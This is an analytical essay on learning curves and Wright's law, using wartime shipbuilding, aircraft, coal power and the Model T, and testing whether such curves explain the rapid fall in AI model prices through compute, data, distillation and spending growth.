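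One of Arrow's examples, the Horndal iron works in Sweden, had no new investment for fifteen years and apparently no important change in its methods, yet output per worker rose by about 2% a year. New machinery is therefore an unlikely explanation. It is harder to separate the effect of experience from that of time, since workers could also have picked up better practices from elsewhere.

The cause may also run the other way. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and producers gain experience as a result. William Nordhaus showed how this distorts a learning curve. Suppose that outside causes lower the cost at a yearly rate *a*, that the true learning exponent is *b*, and that demand would grow at a rate *d* even at a constant price. If a 1% price cut raises sales by ε%, and production grows steadily, the exponent that an analyst measures is:

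measured exponent = (a + bd) / (aε + d)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so *b* is zero. Better materials from other industries lower the cost by 5% a year, demand would grow by 5% a year even if cost stayed constant, and ε is 1. Experience then grows by about 10% a year while cost falls by 5%, so the measured exponent is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. The analyst would report a learning rate of 29% when the true rate is zero.

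If outside causes have no effect, *a* is zero and the formula gives the true exponent. But researchers can't determine *a* from a cost record alone. They can add a time trend to the regression, but when experience grows smoothly, they run into the same problem that made the Nordhaus model perform poorly in the forecasting tests.

### The Liberty ships

Between the end of 1941 and the end of 1944, US shipyards built nearly 2,500 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. The labour needed to build each ship fell steeply, and in 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed much of the improvement to learning. The programme became a common example of learning by doing.

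Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of investment and ship quality. His estimates of the learning rate changed when he included the new investment data, and he found that part of the yards' productivity gain came from lowering quality. In an earlier draft, Thompson (1997) examined Calship, one of the largest yards. He linked its rise in output per worker to more capital per worker and a higher chance of fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. Together with changes in technology and in how fully the yard used its capacity, these accounted for virtually all of the rise.

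Managers may learn from the first ships which machines to buy, so controlling for investment could remove some real learning from the estimate. The fractures are a more serious problem for the estimate. If a ship takes fewer hours to build because its welds are worse, it is a different product, but a curve of labour per ship still shows the change as progress. Measuring the price of AI at a fixed benchmark score partly guards against this error.

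Other work casts doubt on whether experience lasts. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* studied production of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner and found that the data contradicted the rule that cost must fall as cumulative output rises. A model in which experience fades fitted much better. In this model, each month's experience is the new output plus a fraction δ of last month's experience. If δ is 0.96 and the factory makes ten aircraft a month, experience levels off at 250 aircraft, and costs stop falling. If output then drops, experience shrinks and costs rise.

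Forgetting doesn't seem to be universal. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) estimated that the wartime yards forgot much more slowly than earlier studies had reported, and perhaps not at all. Benkard found that only part of the experience gained from building one version of the L-1011 carried over to the next, so a firm that often changes its product may lose some of its progress each time.

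### American production in the Second World War

Wartime production helps researchers test whether experience lowers prices, because demand depended less on price than it usually does. The US armed forces ordered weapons because they needed them in battle, largely regardless of whether the price had fallen. Orders also rose abruptly, levelled off and then dropped, so experience didn't grow at a steady exponential rate. This makes its effect easier to separate from that of time.

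Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 cars a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. This counts against economies of scale as the main cause of the fall in labour hours, although steady improvement with time, rather than with experience, could have produced the same result.

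To separate the two, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of data. One tracked monthly labour per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, including records from Ford's archives. Another gave an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook. The last consisted of price indices for War Department contracts. They then fitted this equation:

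change in log cost = −a − b × (change in log experience)

In the equation, cost declines count as an effect of experience if they are larger in months when experience grows more. Improvement that continues at the same pace however fast experience grows counts as part of *a*, the time trend.

| Data | Learning rate with no time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
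|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The researchers conclude that experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally. In the unit-cost data, adding the time trend cut the estimated learning rate by almost half. The answer to Arrow's question is therefore probably that experience lowers costs, but by less than an ordinary learning curve implies.

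In the first data set, labour per unit fell by an average of 6.6% a month, which would compound to about 55% a year. Zhu found that AI prices across the whole market fell more slowly, by 40% a year. Factories making physical goods can evidently improve very quickly when experience grows by 20% a month, as it did here. But the comparison makes factories look better than they should, because labour is only one part of cost, many of the series began with a product's first units, and the researchers didn't adjust this data set for earlier experience. Unit costs across the wider range of products fell by only 0.8% a month, or about 9% a year.

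The results are also less secure for contract prices. With a time trend included, the effect of experience on these prices was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when each branch of the War Department had its own trend. Different assumptions about pre-war experience could raise the time trend's share to around 70%. The researchers also had no monthly figures for research spending on each product. Research grew quickly during the war, so the estimated effects of both experience and time may include some of its effects.

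Most of these factories were also making fixed designs. Boeing, for example, built 6,981 B-17 bombers and made only small changes to the design after the first 134. Wright studied a similar setting, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer acknowledge that this limits what their results can show about technologies that advance through successive designs.

### What experience stands for

"Experience" in the wartime study covers anything that grows with the amount of a product made. Workers may get quicker, managers may reorganise the line, or a large order may persuade the firm to pay for research. In a study of a large chemical manufacturer, Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen found that experience and cost were most closely linked in products for which the firm had run dedicated research projects. They argued that a firm expecting to make more of a chemical gains more from research into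 making it cheaply, so orders lower costs mostly by making research worthwhile.

Production may not be necessary for improvement. Lafond and colleagues report that Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee found substantial improvement in technologies still in the laboratory, where hardly any production experience had accumulated. Wright's law can't explain this if experience means units produced. Magee and others later found costs falling exponentially in fields where yearly patent output, another measure of experience, did not grow exponentially.

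A defender of the law could count prototypes or experiments as experience instead, which may be reasonable because researchers learn from both. But an analyst who chooses the measure after seeing the costs can nearly always find something that grew at a suitable rate. The law can be tested only if the analyst chooses the measure beforehand and applies the same one to other products.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, explain improvement without relying on production. In their model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which gives them more ideas to combine, and performance rises exponentially. In the fields that researchers had measured, performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. Basnet and Magee attribute the differences partly to design coupling, since a new idea is harder to use when it disrupts other parts of the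 product.

Production and laboratory research can both lower a technology's cost, at different stages or at the same time. Forecasters need to know which contributes more. If laboratory research does, the cost could keep falling even after sales collapsed, as long as someone kept funding the research.

### Curves that flatten or turn upwards

The cost of building coal plants in the United States followed a learning curve for decades, then rose even though utilities kept building plants and gaining experience. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the costs of US coal power from 1882 to 2006. Construction cost per kilowatt of capacity fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off.

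Pollution controls caused at least part of the increase, but they also made the plants cleaner, which cost per kilowatt doesn't measure. The opposite happened with the Liberty ships, whose worsening quality made progress look better than it was.

The efficiency of the plants stalled too. The earliest turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. By about 1960 the average was 32% to 34%, and it stayed there for the next half-century. Thermodynamics limits a typical current design to about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that by roughly a third. Engineers had already made most of those parts highly efficient. But average efficiency in Europe and Japan kept rising, so physics can't be the whole explanation. American utilities may have found that the fuel savings didn't justify a more expensive plant.

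Fuel also limited how far the total cost could fall. The price of coal fluctuated for more than a century with no long-term trend, as expected of a traded commodity. If fuel makes up half the cost of electricity, halving all the other costs saves only a quarter, and progress in building plants can never save more than half. McNerney and colleagues argue that a learning curve suits the cost of building a plant much better than the cost of coal. The curve for the whole product can therefore flatten while one part is still improving.

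The cost per kilowatt of building American nuclear reactors rose steeply during the 1970s and 1980s, even as the industry completed dozens of them. Safety rules changed while reactors were under construction, and utilities often ordered different designs, so builders had less chance to apply what they had learned.

Mature products can also stop getting cheaper because further production adds proportionally little to manufacturers' experience. During the Second World War, contract prices rose for the Quartermaster Corps, which bought common goods such as clothing, while prices fell in the other branches. Manufacturers had made clothing in large quantities long before the war, so even big military orders brought only small savings from experience, which a rise in the cost of materials could easily outweigh.

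Some reversals are temporary. Solar power became more expensive for a few years before 2009, partly because materials cost more, and then started getting cheaper again. Someone looking only at those years might have concluded that the learning curve had ended.

Flat and rising curves are probably more common than the published evidence suggests. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published learning curves and kept only products with a significant rate of improvement and growing production. Researchers have less reason to draw a learning curve for a product that never became cheaper, so an average learning rate from the literature is likely to be too high for a technology chosen at random.

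## Can a learning curve account for AI's pace?

A learning curve can account for AI's pace only if each doubling of experience lowers the price far more than it does for most manufactured goods. If experience is measured by compute, the 13-fold yearly fall in price at fixed performance implies that each doubling lowers the price by about 77%, compared with roughly 20% for many products. Experiments on language models also suggest that the improvement was less steady than a learning curve implies. Much of it came from a few changes in design, better training data and copying from larger models.

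### What to count as experience

An analyst could measure experience in AI development by compute, text generated for users, experiments or years of research work, and each choice rests on a different assumption about how developers learn.

Counting compute assumes that learning comes from doing more calculation, whatever its purpose. This measure has the best data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the largest designers have delivered and converts them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip with 2.3 times the H100's peak speed counts as 2.3 units. The total includes retired chips, so it is cumulative production in Wright's sense. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts the total's growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a lower figure of 2.6-fold for a more recent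 year.

But developers use compute rather than produce it, so measuring their experience by compute is like measuring an aircraft factory's experience by the power of its machine tools. Total compute also rises when chips get faster, so part of the increase reflects chip makers' progress rather than AI developers' experience.

The text that models process is closer to the units Wright counted. Using it to measure experience assumes that developers learn from serving customers. Inference leaves a model's weights unchanged, so any learning has to happen later, when staff study the conversations or train on them. The data are also patchy. Google reported that its models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, but *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that much of this comes from Google's own search engine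 and office software. *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026) reports that use in China has grown 1,000-fold to more than 140 trillion tokens a day. If that took two and a half years, use grew about 16-fold a year. Reasoning models inflate such counts because their answers are longer.

Token counts are also the measure most affected by reverse causation. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is rising faster than the cost of compute is falling. Some of that growth is customers responding to lower prices.

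The number of experiments is probably the best match for how developers learn, but companies don't publish it. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates spending on research compute from spending on other compute at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but this isn't enough to work out how many experiments they ran. A developer's total compute is a rough substitute. OpenAI's grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

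Some economists and forecasters count research effort instead. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) describes the returns to software research, *r*. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. This is Wright's law with research effort in place of cumulative production, and *r* = 1 corresponds to a learning rate of 50%. Published estimates of *r* range from below 1 to above 1. Staff numbers have been growing about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic, but they are an imperfect measure of research effort because they include employees who aren't researchers and leave out the research that AI systems now do.

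### The learning rate each measure implies

With steady growth, the learning exponent is the rate of price decline divided by the growth rate of experience. If the price falls by a factor *p* each year and experience grows by a factor *x*, then:

implied learning rate = 1 − 2^(−ln *p* / ln *x*)

If the price fell 13-fold while compute grew 3.3-fold, each doubling of compute would have cut the price by 77%, because ln 13 / ln 3.3 is 2.15 and 2^(−2.15) is 0.23. With a 3-fold price fall, which is near the slower estimates for quality-adjusted prices, the cut per doubling, or learning rate, is 47%.

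The table repeats the calculation for other measures, including the compute used in frontier training runs, which has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The last column uses the 1.7-fold yearly fall that Zhu found across all models on sale.

| What counts as experience | Growth per year | Learning rate if price falls 13-fold | If 3-fold | If 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, assuming they double | 2 | 92% | 67% | 41% |
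| All AI compute, recent year | 2.6 | 84% | 55% | 32% |
| All AI compute, since 2022 | 3.3 | 77% | 47% | 27% |
| OpenAI's compute, in place of experiments | 4 | 72% | 42% | 23% |
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5 | 67% | 38% | 20% |
| Tokens in China, assuming 2.5 years | 16 | 47% | 24% | 12% |

Every learning rate in the 13-fold column is higher than the 44% that Lafond and colleagues found for transistors. The rates in the 3-fold column are less unusual, and several are close to those for transistors and memory chips. In the last column, AI looks much like an ordinary product whose makers gain experience quickly. The choice of price measure matters about as much as the choice of experience measure.

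The formula also gives the growth in experience needed for a given fall in price. With a learning rate of 20%, experience would have to grow about 2,900-fold a year to produce a 13-fold price fall, and none of these quantities grows nearly that fast. A 3-fold price fall would need growth of about 30-fold a year. Token use in China may have grown that quickly if the 1,000-fold rise took only two years, but falling prices distort token counts more than the other measures. So rapid growth in output can't by itself explain the steep fall in price at fixed performance, and each doubling must also have brought an unusually large gain.

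AI chips alone look quite normal by the standards of earlier industrial technologies. Their performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year while cumulative compute grows 3.3-fold, which gives a learning rate of 21%. Whatever makes AI's pace unusual must come mainly from software.

A learning curve based on compute also predicts that prices will fall more slowly when compute grows more slowly, which can be tested. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023, so the cumulative total is also growing more slowly. If the learning rate stays at 77% while compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the yearly price fall should ease from 13-fold to about 8-fold.

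### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers were measuring algorithmic progress in training before there were good price records. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year (recounted in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

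In 2024, Ho and colleagues reported a much faster rate for language models. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems and estimated that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly 3-fold a year. After an update to the data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

Their method assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate is perhaps as much as nine times slower. Ho has since called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's own best guess is now higher, at 10-fold a year including post-training, but his 80% range runs from 2-fold to 50-fold.

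He also finds such numbers suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10-fold a year would make the later model's software about a million times more efficient. The two have fairly similar designs, so it is hard to see where a factor of a million could come from.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find the source of the gains. Most current language models are *Transformers*, a design from 2017 that relates each token directly to the earlier ones. Before that, many researchers used LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and keep a running memory.

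The researchers replaced modern components of a small Transformer with older alternatives, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. The components included the procedure that adjusts the weights and the way the model tracks word order. Most of the modern components each reduced the compute needed by less than half.

The gains also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from moving away from an LSTM, multiply to 21.7, but when the researchers combined all the changes, training became only 7.9 times more efficient. Even with estimates from other studies for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total gain at this small scale was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

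### Gains that grow with scale

The missing factor could come from innovations that help more when a developer uses more compute. To check this, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to about 20 million and 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Loss is the model's error in predicting text, *C* is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so extra compute helps the Transformer more. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute the LSTM needs:

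compute ratio = constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = constant × C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, *C*, more than doubles its advantage. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Changing four of the modern Transformer's components back to older versions left its exponent almost the same, at 0.089, so those refinements hardly affected how well the model scaled.

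The researchers identified one other improvement that depends on scale, a better balance between model size and training data. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade one against the other. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, put too much compute into model size, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" study corrected it. Such mistakes waste little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones.

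When extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, the gains are 352-fold from the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together they multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

The estimate extrapolates a very long way, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 arithmetic operations to 2023 models that used about 10^22. When the researchers made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, and kept the results at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, but all these calculations assume that the fitted curves continue. Few people have tried to scale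 up LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap.

If the result is even roughly right, much of what looked like steady learning was something else. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their models. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, a statistical study could find algorithmic progress of about 39% a year, even though nobody improved an algorithm after the switch.

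Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which run only part of the model for each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold.

Wright's law describes many small gains from practice. Progress in these experiments looks more like two large discoveries that became more valuable as budgets grew. Experience may still have contributed, because researchers corrected Kaplan scaling only after training many models of different sizes. But that correction was a single jump, and a curve fitted to earlier progress wouldn't have predicted its size or date.

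Scale-dependence explains progress at the frontier better than it explains falling prices. Customers can buy the same score from smaller and smaller models, but small models gain least from these discoveries, so something else must have made them so much better. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain they associate with a decade of Moore's law.

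### Better data and copying from larger models

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement in AI that compute doesn't explain, because much of it comes from better training data. Early developers trained models on web pages with little filtering, whereas current ones select pages carefully, pay experts to write examples and generate text with other models.

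Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested part of this idea. They took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of design and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest amount of training computation they used, 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times more efficient and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient.

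Using the newest data and the newest design together improved results 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so they overlap here too. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, a 1.57-fold gain is a learning rate of only 18%. On this evidence, the software would fit an ordinary learning curve, but the experiment left out post-training and data written by experts or by other models.

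Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. Many design changes made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't show. Large models may also gain less from careful filtering because they have room to learn from mediocre text. Most of the newer collections are selections from the same fixed archive of web pages, and developers can't keep improving their selection indefinitely.

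*Distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, could matter more for prices. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer weights, and training it took 3% of the compute. Ho notes that researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model. Some of the efficiency they record therefore comes from the earlier training of the large model.

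*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes distillation as the main reason inference efficiency has improved about 3-fold a year. As the best models get better, small models trained on their output reach scores that once required a large model. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, which fits this explanation. But the essay offers no direct measurement of distillation's effect, and Ho points out that some studies found very fast progress even when they tried to exclude distilled models.

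The essay also examines how much cheaper it has become to reproduce an old model. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's small open project nanochat now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A possible breakdown is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to 600, but they show how several moderate improvements can combine to produce a very large one.

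### Does spending drive the trend?

AI may be improving quickly because developers keep spending more on it, rather than because of a learning curve. The cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the compute they use has grown fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending would account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute, and cheaper computation for the rest. Axios reported in April that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, although some of that pays for future capacity and existing systems.

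Growth in spending, like growth in experience, can't explain AI's pace by itself. Suppose a battery maker quadrupled its budget every year and each doubling of spending cut its costs by 20%. Two doublings would leave costs at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of their old level, a fall of 36% a year. For the price to fall 13-fold in a year, each doubling would have to cut it by 72%. Spending can explain why the doublings come so often, but not why each one brings such a large improvement.

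Scale-dependence and distillation could supply the missing part of the explanation. If Transformers gain more from compute than earlier designs did, a larger budget makes the Transformer a more valuable discovery. And if developers can distil a frontier model into small, cheap ones, a single expensive training run lowers the price of many abilities. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most algorithmic progress. On this view, some of what researchers have counted as separate algorithmic progress is an effect of spending.

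There is also evidence that progress doesn't depend only on bigger training runs. Patel and Han held compute fixed and still found a 15-fold improvement. In February 2026, Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. But better data costs money too. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Karpathy's nanochat comes closer to testing progress on a small budget, but it relied on chips and a text collection that others had spent heavily to develop.

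A close match between spending and progress is weak evidence that spending drives progress, because investors also give AI companies more money when the models improve. It would be more informative to see what happened to prices if chip deliveries stopped growing. If deliveries stayed at their current level after a year in which the total had grown 3.3-fold, cumulative compute would grow about 1.7-fold in the next year and 1.4-fold in the year after. With a learning rate of 77%, the yearly fall in price at fixed performance would shrink from 13-fold to about 3-fold and then 2-fold. Progress should also slow if spending is the cause, though perhaps later, since developers could keep distilling the best existing models for a while. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year long after spending and deliveries had levelled off, neither the learning curve nor spending would adequately explain the decline.

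## Why does it take years to change a manufactured product?

A change to one part of a manufactured product often forces changes to other parts. The maker then has to build new tools, test the result, sometimes get official approval, and replace the versions people already own. Developing a new car has usually taken three to five years. Some Chinese firms now do it in about two, so part of the delay comes from how companies organise the work. Software avoids several of these steps, but a large program can be as hard to redesign as a machine.

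### A model of parts that affect one another

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of how design coupling slows improvement. Their imaginary product has *n* components, and its cost is the sum of theirs. A change to any component affects *d* components, counting itself. Improvement happens by trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
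2. Find the components whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in this group, including the one picked.
4. If the group's new total cost is lower than the old one, keep all the changes. Otherwise, discard them all.

When *d* is 1, each component's cost is independent of the others. Suppose a new version of a component is equally likely to have any cost from 0 to 1. If the current version costs *c*, a new one is cheaper with probability *c*, and a cheaper one costs half as much on average. Each improvement therefore halves the cost on average but makes the next improvement about half as likely, so doubling the number of attempts halves the cost.

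Random attempts at improvement succeed much less often when components are coupled, because several random draws have to turn out well together. Suppose every component already costs a tenth of its maximum. An attempt to improve one uncoupled component has a 1 in 10 chance of success. The chance is 1 in 222 for a group of three coupled components and 1 in 3.6 million for a group of ten.

After a large number of attempts *t*, the cost follows this rule:

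cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The chance that a random new version costs less than *c* is proportional to c^γ. If γ is 1, halving a component's cost halves the chance of beating it next time, and if γ is 2, it cuts that chance to a quarter. The rule has the same form as Wright's law, with attempts in place of units produced, so:

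learning rate = 1 − 2^(−1/(γd))

The table shows the results when γ is 1.

| Coupling (*d*) | Learning rate | Further attempts needed to halve the cost after the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 3 | 21% | 700 |
| 10 | 7% | 102,300 |

A coupling of 3 gives a learning rate close to the 20% that Wright found for aircraft. This only weakly supports the model, because a coupling of 1 with a γ of 3 gives the same rate, and nobody has a good independent way to measure γ.

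According to the model, a product's eventual learning rate depends on how many other parts each change disturbs. The number of components doesn't appear in the exponent, so having more of them delays steady improvement but doesn't change the eventual rate. A car's thousands of parts therefore aren't enough to explain why it improves slowly.

In real products, some components are more tightly coupled than others. A component can get cheaper when engineers redesign it directly or when they redesign another component that affects it. How quickly its cost falls depends on whichever of these redesigns affects the fewest components. The slowest component to improve eventually limits how quickly the whole product gets cheaper. In simulations with seven components, a single bottleneck came to dominate the total cost, which then stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly whenever an attempt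 to improve the bottleneck succeeded.

Unlike in the model, engineers don't try changes at random, and they can redesign the connections between parts to reduce coupling. The model also covers only how coupling affects the number of attempts an improvement needs, not how long each attempt takes. A factory that tries one change a month would need 58 years to make 700 attempts, while a team that can run 1,000 automated trials a day would need less than a day.

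### Do coupled technologies improve more slowly?

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction on 27 technologies. They needed to measure coupling in products as different as batteries and aircraft, so they used the wording of patents. Two readers read 60 patents and marked passages in which one part or function interfered with another. The researchers then chose six words that often appeared in these passages, including "prevent", "overcome" and "undesirable", and counted them in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology.

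Aircraft patents used these words most often and CT scanner patents least often. As the model predicts, technologies with lower counts tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it stayed positive in 20 random selections of 14 technologies.

A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates, so other causes could explain most of it. The word count is also a crude measure. Patent writers in an old, crowded field may have more earlier inventions to criticise. If old fields also improve slowly, the same correlation would appear even if coupling had no effect.

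Making parts more independent would make a machine easier to change, but Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee draw on, argued that physics limits how independent the parts can be in machines that carry a lot of power. To transfer power efficiently, engineers have to match each component to the next, so changing one means changing the other. Chip designers handle tiny amounts of power and can waste some of it to keep one circuit from disturbing another. Machines also produce side effects such as heat and vibration, and weight limits encourage designers to give one part several jobs. An airliner's wing, for example, provides lift, holds fuel and often carries the engines.

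Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the comparison to almost everything patented in the United States. They sorted about 5 million patents into 1,757 fields and measured how central each field's patents were in the citation network. A central patent lies on many of the citation chains that connect earlier inventions to later ones. For 30 technologies with known performance records, centrality was closely related to the rate of improvement, so they used that relationship to estimate the rate for every field.

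The fields improved by an average of 19% a year, and more than four-fifths of them improved by less than 25%. The 20 fastest-improving fields all involved software. The rates are logarithmic, so the table also converts them into yearly factors.

| Field | Estimated improvement per year | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Network management software | 228.8% | 9.9 |
| Engine-control software | 175.9% | 5.8 |
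| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.53 |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 1.15 |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 1.14 |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 1.09 |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 1.07 |
| Candles | 2.8% | 1.03 |

On this scale, a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI would be 256%, and a 3-fold fall would be 110%. The comparison is loose, because price at fixed performance isn't the same as the performance these estimates describe. But it suggests that AI's pace is less unusual among software technologies than among manufactured goods.

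The ranking is more believable than the highest figures. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods. The highest rate measured in the group's earlier work was about 65%, so an estimate of 228.8% is far outside the range they could check.

The slowest-improving fields include candles, handles, clothes hangers and towing hitches, which have few parts to interfere with one another. Low coupling is evidently not enough for fast improvement. Simple objects may already be about as good as buyers need, or they may benefit little from discoveries in other fields, which Singh and colleagues consider the main source of rapid progress.

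The number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, accounted for only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. This is evidence against the simple explanation that fields improve faster when more money and effort go into them. However, patent counts are a poor guide to spending, and the adjustment to centrality may have removed some of the effect of a field's size.

### Ford's change from the Model T

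As a company gets better at making a product, the product can become harder to change. Ford built about 15 million Model Ts between 1908 and 1927, and cut the price from $850 to less than $300. William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne, in *Limits of the Learning Curve* (1974), calculated that the price fell by about 15% with each doubling of output. Ford achieved this by keeping one basic design and buying machines that each did one job on one part quickly.

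By the mid-1920s, buyers increasingly wanted closed cars, and General Motors was updating its models often. Ford could put a closed body on the Model T, but the extra weight strained an engine and chassis that dated from 1908. Ford stopped making the Model T in May 1927. Its replacement, the Model A, went on sale in December, after Ford had replaced or rebuilt thousands of machine tools and laid off tens of thousands of workers. Chevrolet, a General Motors brand, outsold Ford that year.

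Abernathy and Wayne argued that the same specialisation that lowered Ford's costs made its product hard to change. A specialised machine lowers costs only until the product changes, when it must be rebuilt or scrapped. The further Ford moved down the learning curve, the more it had invested in the old design. A milder version of the problem is common. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, noted that changing the model partway through a production contract can push costs back up.

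Henry Ford made the shutdown worse by stopping the old production line well before the new one was ready. The historian David Hounshell contrasted this with Chevrolet, which had more general-purpose machines and stopped production for about three weeks to switch to a six-cylinder engine for its 1929 cars. Manufacturers can therefore keep some flexibility if they accept higher costs. AI developers face less of this trade-off because the chips that run one model can usually run its successor.

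### From the first drawing to the road

*Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) covers 29 new cars from 20 companies. The average project took 54 months from the first work on the concept to the start of sales. The quickest took 35 months and the slowest 97. The companies chose which projects to submit and tended to pick successful ones, so typical projects may have taken longer.

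Development begins with a written concept, which planners turn into targets for cost, styling and performance. Engineers then draw possible designs, build prototypes, test them and start again if the results fall short. Each round takes time partly because engineers have to build a physical prototype before they can test it. An average project used about 2.6 million hours of engineering work, not counting most of the suppliers' work or the design of the factory process.

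Tooling is the stage in which engineers plan the production line and order equipment, including the dies that press sheet metal into body panels. A die fits one shape, so if a designer later moves the edge of a door, the toolmaker may have to alter the die or make another. Ordering tools early saves time, but it wastes money if the design changes. Clark and colleagues argue that overlapping design and tooling works best when designers share unfinished plans and production engineers respond as they go, so that both groups catch problems before the design is final.

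Testing continues throughout the project, and some of it is hard to speed up. A car that covers 500 kilometres a day takes 30 days to complete a 15,000-kilometre reliability test. Ten cars can cover ten times that distance in the same month, but none of them will show the wear of a car driven 150,000 kilometres. Software developers can run thousands of tests at once, though they too have to wait for faults that appear only after long use.

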